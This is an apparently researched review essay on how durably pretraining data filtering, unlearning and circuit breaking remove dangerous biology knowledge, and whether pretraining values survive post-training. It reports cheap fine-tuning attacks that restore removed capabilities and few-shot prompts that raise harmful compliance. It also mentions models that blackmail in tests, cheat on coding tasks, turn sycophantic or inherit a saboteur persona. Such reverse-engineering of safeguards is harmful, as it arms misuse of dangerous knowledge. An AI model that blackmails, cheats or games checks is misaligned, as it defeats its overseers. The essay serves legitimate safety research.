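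Filtering still had a big effect on the other tests. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models wrote their own answers, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, but others were fluent and false, such as the claim that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Filtering out a subject doesn't necessarily stop a model from answering questions about it, and false answers could be dangerous in a subject like medicine.

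### How much training brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, roughly 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. They report that the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much in absolute terms.

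In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such training run would cost about 50 dollars. They also interpret the 305 million tokens differently, as the maximum needed to recover the lost performance.

Finding suitable text is probably the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and that collecting truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But they say nobody understands well how the effort put into collecting such material affects the results of training on it.

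*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found much faster recovery. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They then trained the largest filtered model further on biomedical papers from PubMed. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. That is about 0.0005% of the roughly 20.6 billion tokens used in pretraining.

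Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. The filtered models were clearly worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this training cost between $47 and $79.

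According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That justification is weak when filtering costs 80 dollars to reverse and the missing data is public, as it mostly is for proteins.

Dollar figures can also make the studies look more different than they are. Maiwald and colleagues report that recovery in a 3-billion-parameter model took 14 to 24 quintillion operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens.

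| Researchers | Model and subject | Pretraining tokens | Further training | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biology questions | 550 billion | 305 million (end of the test) | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, medical papers | about 20.6 billion | 0.1 million | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | 315 billion | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion | about 0.25% to 0.4% |

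The protein model needed the largest share of pretraining to recover, yet Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't durable, while O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models state-of-the-art in tamper resistance. Both conclusions are reasonable, because filtering lasts much longer than safeguards added after pretraining, but anyone who has the right text can still reverse it with little compute.

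### Why the figures are so far apart

As a share of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' figure is more than 100 times Glarou and Jaggi's. Some of this gap arises because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on biomedical papers, which depends partly on style. A model can learn the usual order of a paper's sections and how researchers hedge their conclusions from a small sample, without learning any medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts.

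But Shilov and colleagues, who also measured loss, found much slower recovery. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The filtered models needed between 85 and 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered one, hundreds of times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's models needed.

One likely reason is that the two unfiltered models learned from different sources. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine mostly from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up on PubMed papers partly by learning how such papers are written. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already learned the style of Wikipedia's biology articles by training on them, so the filtered models could not catch up this way.

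How much capability a filter removes probably also depends on the subject. Health comes up in writing about cookery, sport, history and family life, so even a strict filter leaves a model with some basis for learning medicine. Filtering out protein sequences may leave it less to build on.

The threshold for recovery also depends on how good the unfiltered model is, because a filtered model needs little training to catch up with one that has learned little medicine. Glarou and Jaggi trained their unfiltered model on 20 tokens per parameter, and O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 80. Glarou and Jaggi also recorded when the filtered model caught up, while 305 million tokens is only the point where O'Brien and colleagues stopped.

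The effect of model size is unclear. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens than their smallest, 0.10 million compared with 0.13 million. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training relative to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Their larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had put them further behind the unfiltered models, which outweighed the faster learning. They trained every size on the same number of tokens, whereas the other two teams gave larger models more, which may explain part of the disagreement. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so extending either trend to those would be risky.

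Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model that lacks information about a subject won't necessarily be slow to relearn it. They could also remove the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had over the unfiltered ones without changing what either model had learned. Relearning speed is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model knows.

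### Why unlearning wears off sooner

*Unlearning* tries to remove a capability from a model that already has it. A widely used method called RMU trains the model so that its internal activations become close to random when it reads about the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model regained its knowledge of biology after 13 million tokens, compared with 92 million for their most strictly filtered model. With the filtered model as the reference for an ignorant one, that gives

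R = 13 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.14

The unlearned model therefore still had a lot of latent knowledge. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as Rathi and Radford's largest unlearned model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. R is then 0.67 if the document-filtered model counts as ignorant, or 0.08 if the token-filtered model does. The document-filtered model had probably learned some medicine from passing remarks in the remaining documents.

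Unlearning can be reversed quickly because it is a brief adjustment to a network that has already learned the subject. Pretraining builds many connections between facts, and unlearning seems to disrupt the model's access to these connections without removing most of them. A small adjustment in the other direction can then restore access, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts themselves. This fits how Rathi and Radford's models recovered. The unlearned model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

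O'Brien and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. Models protected by *circuit breaking*, another method that scrambles activations after pretraining, quickly began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models didn't improve. The articles can hardly have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

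Glarou and Jaggi's figures seem to contradict this, because their models with RMU relearned more *slowly* than filtered ones. But they had already filtered those models before applying RMU, so there was less hidden knowledge to restore. They also tested suppression during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model slightly worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed papers each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

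| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one (R ≈ 20). Developers can apparently make a model slower to learn a subject than one that was never trained on it. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of pretraining, and after longer training the suppressed model was no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

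Shilov and colleagues tried another approach, in which text that a classifier identified as biology could change only a small set of parameters during training. They set those parameters to zero at the end. The model then took as long to relearn biology as the most strictly filtered model. The method is also less affected by the classifier's mistakes than filtering is, because biology text that the classifier misses still tends to change mostly the same parameters. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

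### When someone supplies the text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could use information supplied to them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read, which a model learns from text on every other subject.

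Circuit breaking worked better here and kept models from answering even when the prompt included the abstract. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

How serious this is depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model, though a model might still help by explaining a difficult paper to a person who couldn't follow it. The ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

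A model with a deeper gap in its knowledge may also be worse at using what it reads. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models almost always misused medical terms, even when the question contained them. These models were much smaller and had no abstract to consult, so this doesn't directly contradict the other result.

Developers also need a filtered model to recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse consumers' health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

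The token-filtered model probably just detects unfamiliar material, so refusal is easy to teach but imprecise. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily get them to answer questions about headaches but refuse ones about viruses.

### Working it out from what remains

The possibility that a model might infer the missing knowledge has received the least attention. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), earlier research found that models fine-tuned on partial clues could work out what the clues described, even when no single clue was enough, much as a person could identify an unnamed city from its distances to several others. If a model can do this with dangerous knowledge, a filter that checks documents one at a time could let through every clue the model needs.

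Larger models seem to be better at inferring missing knowledge from clues in their training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and later used them to infer which chatbot had written a set of examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. A filter that works on a small research model might therefore leave enough clues for a more capable one.

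*Beyond Safe Data* found such inferences with invented drugs, and models make them about grammar too. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, cite studies in which models learned a grammatical construction even after all direct examples of it were removed from the training text. But grammar has regularities that a model can extend to new cases, while a particular drug's name or an experiment's result often can't be inferred from anything else.

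When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the protein models' training data, performance on the other families was largely unaffected, but training on those families didn't readily make up for the missing ones. But further training on permitted data alone restored part of the lost performance on one task.

A model can also seem to infer knowledge that it actually learned from text a filter missed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained a few words of French, and the model picked up basic French from them. Shilov and colleagues tested this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering out the Spanish stories quickly became less effective when even a small share of them stayed in the training data.

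Knowledge can also be present without showing up in a model's answers. Researchers at Scale, a data company, and at several universities and safety organisations found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to do more than leave the filtered models ignorant of the removed subject, by adding synthetic documents with false information about it. This often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar with biology vocabulary and helped them guess.

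None of these filtering studies covers all four senses of "gone":

| Researchers | Direct questions | Relearning | Supplied material | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rathi and Radford | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Loss on biology text only | Yes | No | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Yes | Yes | No | No |
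| Maiwald and colleagues | Prediction tasks | Yes | No | Partly |

### Losing a rule while its examples stay

Filtering might also remove abilities unintentionally. Li and Sreedhar trained a very small model (11.5 million parameters) on web text. Early in training, it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and after 925 steps it followed this rule in 94% of new cases. By step 3,500 it almost always used "he", although the training data still contained just as much evidence for the rule. A more common pattern, the general preference for "he" in web text, had displaced the rule. The model still handled sentences about boys correctly, so it had not lost the ability to process such sentences.

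Whether a rule survived depended on how often the training text showed it overriding the competing pattern. Li and Sreedhar conclude that filtering could eliminate a rare rule without deleting any examples of it. In principle, this could happen if a developer replaced a large group of other documents with ones that favour the competing pattern. This is an inference from their results, as they didn't run a filtering experiment. Larger models may be less likely to lose the rule. In a family of public models, it collapsed in the smaller ones but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

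Li and Sreedhar couldn't restore a lost rule, even with far more supporting examples in the training text than the rule normally needs to survive. In the knowledge experiments, a modest amount of further training was enough to restore the missing subject. Those models trained on that subject alone, while Li and Sreedhar's model was still training on ordinary web text in which "he" was more common. This may explain why the rule was so much harder to restore.

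### What this means for curated collections

A curated collection can leave out a dangerous subject without anyone deciding to exclude it. KL3M, with its government documents, presumably contains little advice from hobbyist forums. But a collection can also include a dangerous subject by accident. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, used text from the PubMed section of the Common Pile to restore medical knowledge. A developer who chooses sources by copyright status could end up with more sensitive biology than a filtered web scrape contains.

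Even when a curated collection omits a subject, its developer has no unfiltered version to compare it with. An archive of novels and court decisions may include a poisoning trial that describes chemistry nobody looked for. Passing references like this matter. GPT-2 learned some French from the small amount left after non-English pages were filtered out of its training data. Developers of curated collections would therefore need to test their models directly on dangerous subjects and filter individual sources where necessary.

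Leaving out whole sources may help because it also removes related material from which a model could infer the missing facts. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology, raised the number of tokens needed to relearn biology only from 85 million to 92 million. That is a small gain for losing so much useful text, at least for a model this small.

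Developers could apply the same tests to knowledge that a curator would rather have kept. A model trained mostly on judges' opinions may know little about how the people they convicted described their own lives. If this gap is like the ones in these experiments, a few memoirs in the prompt would help immediately, and a modest amount of further training could fill much of it. But Li and Sreedhar's result suggests that a few memoirs included from the start might have little influence if court decisions vastly outnumber them. Their evidence comes from pronouns in a tiny model, so this is only a hypothesis. A developer could test it by keeping every memoir in the collection but varying their share of it, then checking whether the model can still give the convicted person's side of a case.

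## Do values learned from pretraining text survive later training?

Some values learned from pretraining text survive later training. Fine-tuning on example answers can quickly replace the opinions a model expresses, but pretraining still affects traits that those examples don't cover. Later training also tends to suppress an old behaviour without removing the mechanisms that produce it. If post-training overwrote every disposition, the choice of pretraining text would affect what a model knows but hardly change its values.

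Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test and found that stories about well-behaved AIs still made a difference after post-training. Most other evidence covers a single stage of training.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Safety training often weakens when someone fine-tunes a model on a small amount of new data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens because a model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further, a tendency the paper calls *elasticity*.

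Their argument starts from data compression. A program that gives a token the probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means smaller files. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and post-training as a single job of compressing all the data together. A model of limited size saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well, so a disturbance mostly damages its fit to the smaller ones. Under their assumptions,

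size of a dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the pretraining and post-training datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same pull. The larger dataset is the stiffer spring in this analogy, so a disturbance to the model changes its fit to that dataset less. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 1 billion for post-training, a disturbance would change the fit to the post-training data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

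The mathematics describes a model that fits all its data at once, but real post-training comes last and so has the most recent influence on the parameters. If the argument were literally true, it would also be hard to explain why such small post-training datasets work as well as they do. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of text.

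The first experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Three base models were fine-tuned, with checkpoints saved along the way. Earlier checkpoints were then trained on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence that models move back more easily, because a less trained checkpoint might write more predictable answers.

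In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Their higher starting point would explain the faster decline but not the worse final result. The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

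But the second round of fine-tuning explicitly taught bad behaviour, so the models may have learned it from those examples rather than reverting to earlier behaviour. The mathematics problems that weakened refusals in Maini and colleagues' models are better evidence of reversion, because they taught neither safe nor unsafe behaviour.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a medium-sized version of GPT-2 to see what preference training changes. Part of each layer works like a large set of switches, and its output is

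Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the network's current internal state, and kᵢ is the pattern that turns on switch i. The function σ converts the match between x and kᵢ into a strength mᵢ. The switch adds vᵢ to the state, which makes some words more likely.

Lee and colleagues looked for the switches that promote abuse by training a probe to recognise toxic comments and picking the 128 vectors vᵢ closest to the probe's direction. One mostly promoted obscenities, and another promoted words like "idiots" and "stupid". Subtracting only the obscenity vector during generation lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

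Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. The score fell because tiny changes throughout the network shifted x away from the patterns that turn those switches on. If x · kᵢ was 3 before training and the combined shift subtracts 4, the result is −1 and the switch stays almost off, but the vector it would add is still there. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

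The experiment used one small, old model and a short round of training, so longer post-training might change the vectors themselves. Still, the result is one reason why good behaviour after preference training doesn't prove that the pretraining text has lost its influence.

### The base model's part in its own correction

Pretraining can also affect the signal that developers use to correct a model. In reinforcement learning, this signal is often a score from a *reward model*. Developers usually build the reward model by fine-tuning a language model on people's choices between answers, so it starts out with that language model's leanings.

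*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, and Llama-based models to words about achievement and independence. One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version "Freedom".

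The researchers found the same difference in the base models before any post-training. They also trained their own reward models with matched data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable.

In the idealised mathematics of this kind of training, the final model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. If the base model gives "freedom" a probability of 30% and "love" 10%, a reward that doubles the weight of "love" alone still leaves "freedom" ahead by three to two. The base model therefore has an effect twice, first as the starting point and again through the reward model built on it.

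Gemma and Llama differ in much more than their pretraining text, so these results don't show which documents produced the difference in values. Ranking "love" above "freedom" is also very different from handling somebody's private files as an assistant.

Another large study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most of the models differed more from their closest country than any two countries did from each other. The paper attributes a model's expressed values to its *prior* (dispositions in its parameters), its prompt and its reasoning. Some values change with a different prompt, while others change only with further training, so the study doesn't show that pretraining fixes them permanently.

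But the prior includes every change post-training made to the parameters, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of values to current alignment practice. They introduce this resistance to correction with an emoji-guessing test in which models kept repeating wrong answers. The study is evidence that some values resist prompting, but not of which training stage produced them.

### How fine-tuning replaces opinions

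In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that four Llama and Qwen base models expressed through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at regular intervals and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of generated instructions and answers, instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration, but each shift matched the most common stance in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

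Preference training changed opinions less, but by more than the "minimal to no" drift Bhatia and colleagues describe. One method raised support on climate change by 27 points. In the usual datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style, so they provide little evidence about which stance to adopt. When the researchers generated pairs with opposite stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the preferred answers opposed immigration.

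The training method also affects how easily later training can remove an opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture made every version balanced, even those that had almost always sided with one party. DPO on an even mixture left most of the original leaning in place. In some sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture restored balance. These leanings came from earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure how durable leanings from pretraining are.

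Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in commercial models. In 2026, researchers there gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared them with the released versions. The two sets made misaligned choices, refused harmless requests, gave unsafe answers and cheated on programming tasks at very similar rates. The training stages after SFT therefore seem to contribute little to these traits in Gemini. The researchers attribute the traits to pretraining and SFT together, and they warn against assuming that other model families work the same way.

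Post-training can also determine the details of a trait. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines when models give up a verdict because the user disagrees. Across 29 families of checkpoints, the questions on which a base model did this had almost nothing in common with those on which the released model did, with a median similarity of 0.03 on a scale where the released model's own pattern scores 1. OLMo-3's separate post-training routes led to quite different patterns.

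Post-training changes even how a model predicts people will behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts on 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries, where people behave more as textbooks recommend.

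Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. In a repeated game, people retaliate and hold grudges, and a model that predicts reasonable behaviour from everyone will miss this. Base models still beat post-trained models at prediction by about five to one when both received the same plain-text prompt, so the change isn't limited to chat conversations. Nobody tested whether a little further training would restore the earlier predictions.

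Whether a value survives also depends on the subject of post-training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers used midtraining to teach models compassion for animals. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training on programming preserved it. A value learned from earlier text may therefore last only because later examples are unrelated to it.

### Evidence about a character

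Marks and colleagues offer an account that makes room for both sides. In their *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and post-training provides evidence about which of them the assistant is. We can write this as

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose that after pretraining, the assistant has a 1% chance of being a saboteur and a 99% chance of being a careful programmer. The saboteur writes insecure code 90% of the time, and the careful programmer 1% of the time. Training on one example of insecure code raises the saboteur's probability to 48%, and a second example raises it to almost 99%. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but this calculation shows how a few revealing answers can outweigh a great deal of pretraining.

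If the saboteur and the careful programmer would give the same help with a spreadsheet, training on a million examples of that help leaves their relative probabilities as they were after pretraining. On this account, pretraining text matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. This would also explain why preference pairs in which both responses take the same stance hardly change a model's opinions.

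The account fits several odd results that Marks and colleagues collect. A model trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because complying with that request is no sign of malice. Developers can use this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, when they can't remove a bad example.

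Researchers can explain almost any pair of behaviours after the fact by proposing a suitable character, so successful predictions are stronger evidence than explanations. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is one consistent character, or that its character explains everything a model does.

### Why filtering the later data can fail

If fine-tuning examples have so much influence, developers could try deleting the ones that show an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It considers seven possible reasons:

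| Possible reason | How the trait would survive the filter |
|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Very mild examples remain and teach stronger forms of the trait |
| Subliminal learning | Answers pass on traits of the model that wrote them, even on unrelated subjects |
| Persona from pretraining | Some examples identify the assistant as Gemini, and the model adds traits it associates with Gemini |
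| Persona from post-training | The remaining examples still fit an assistant with the trait |
| Underspecification | No example covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | The questions themselves encourage the trait, even with good answers |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait |

One study examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, and it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and varied only which model wrote the answers. The date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Since the base model and the prompts were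 the same, both traits came mostly from the answers.

The researchers then looked for the answers that caused each behavior. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

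After deleting an example, the model seems to learn what to do from similar behaviour in the remaining answers, whereas a replacement shows it what to do instead. Good examples had the same advantage over removal in pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes how the team later used good examples to add traits on purpose. Training on documents about Gemini's good traits, then on conversations that demonstrated them, taught Gemini 3 Flash to show those traits even in unfamiliar situations.

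The distress seems to have a different origin. It decreased with the new prompts but depended little on the teacher, so the researchers suspect it comes from something specific to Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, though they didn't establish what. The two base models also appear to differ, since Olmo's showed much less distress than Gemini's after training on the same data. The blackmail results are noisier, and Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely identifies the opportunity.

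*Subliminal learning* would be the hardest of the seven to prevent. A student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's answers even if those answers are unrelated to the trait and have passed a filter. The known effect depends on both models starting from the same initial parameters. A plausible reason is that each parameter then has a similar function in both models, so training the student to match the teacher on one subject also makes it more like the teacher on others.

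Google DeepMind counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning in this case, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail.

Liu and colleagues found that political leanings passed from teacher to student models through tasks with no explicit opinion questions. The teachers were Llama models, but the students also included Qwen and OLMo models. Shared parameters can't explain transfer between different model families, so the teachers' answers probably contained subtle cues to their opinions. Whatever the cause, a filter for stated opinions would not prevent this transfer.

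### Why leaving text out works better for knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering left their models with a lasting lack of knowledge about dangerous biology, but other researchers had found that filtering out toxic or harmful text could make a model less safe. O'Brien's group suggests that the results differ because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't require precise knowledge.

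O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two of the models from Maini and colleagues' Safety Pretraining project. Both had ordinary instruction tuning, but only one had been pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The researchers attacked both models in several ways and measured compliance with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, and it was substantially more vulnerable when the prompt contained a few examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models, as it had helped protect the biology models.

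The persona account may explain why examples in the prompt work, since each one is evidence that the assistant complies with everything, but it doesn't explain why filtering made this worse. The test also involved only one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

Another explanation is that models comply with harmful requests because instruction tuning teaches them to do what people ask, not because they learned from harmful text. Filtering can remove the knowledge a model needs to answer such requests well, but developers still have to train it to refuse.

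Dispositions that do come from pretraining text are hard to filter out. Suppose 40 documents describe a certain laboratory procedure and 4 million express contempt for somebody. A filter that catches 95% of each leaves 2 documents about the procedure and 200,000 contemptuous ones. Two documents may be too few for a model to learn the exact steps, but 200,000 are plenty for it to learn how contempt sounds. A model could even piece contempt together from a jealous rival in a novel, a hostile cross-examination and a sarcastic restaurant review, and then direct it at anyone, but it can't work out the temperature of a chemical reaction from such scattered examples.

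Some evidence doesn't fit a neat division between knowledge and dispositions. In *Beyond Safe Data*, models worked out which invented drug caused a dangerous effect without being trained on the harmful statements. Other models learned a grammatical construction after researchers removed every direct example. So knowledge can also return after filtering, if the remaining text implies it.

Filtering out text can also weaken a disposition. Deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotyping in the small models that Trhlik and colleagues trained, and removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' base model. Both results are for base models, but they show that filtering can affect a model's values.

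A disposition can even depend on a single fact. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had demonstrated this behavior. Nothing else in the training text would have led it to use German, so a filter that removed those statements could presumably have prevented this disposition as easily as it removes a fact.

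By contrast, deleting the clearest examples of Gemini's date confusion, which were in about 7% of the prompts, did not remove it, even though it concerns a simple fact. The confusion persisted because the remaining answers were still consistent with an assistant that doubts the date.

The effect of removing something from the training text depends on how much of the remaining text implies it. Few ordinary documents imply the details of a dangerous procedure, so omitting those details works fairly well until someone supplies the missing text. Most values are implied almost everywhere, because people show what they admire or despise while writing about other things. To change such a value by selecting text, a developer would have to change the whole mix of writers, which is easier to do by choosing sources than by deleting individual pages.
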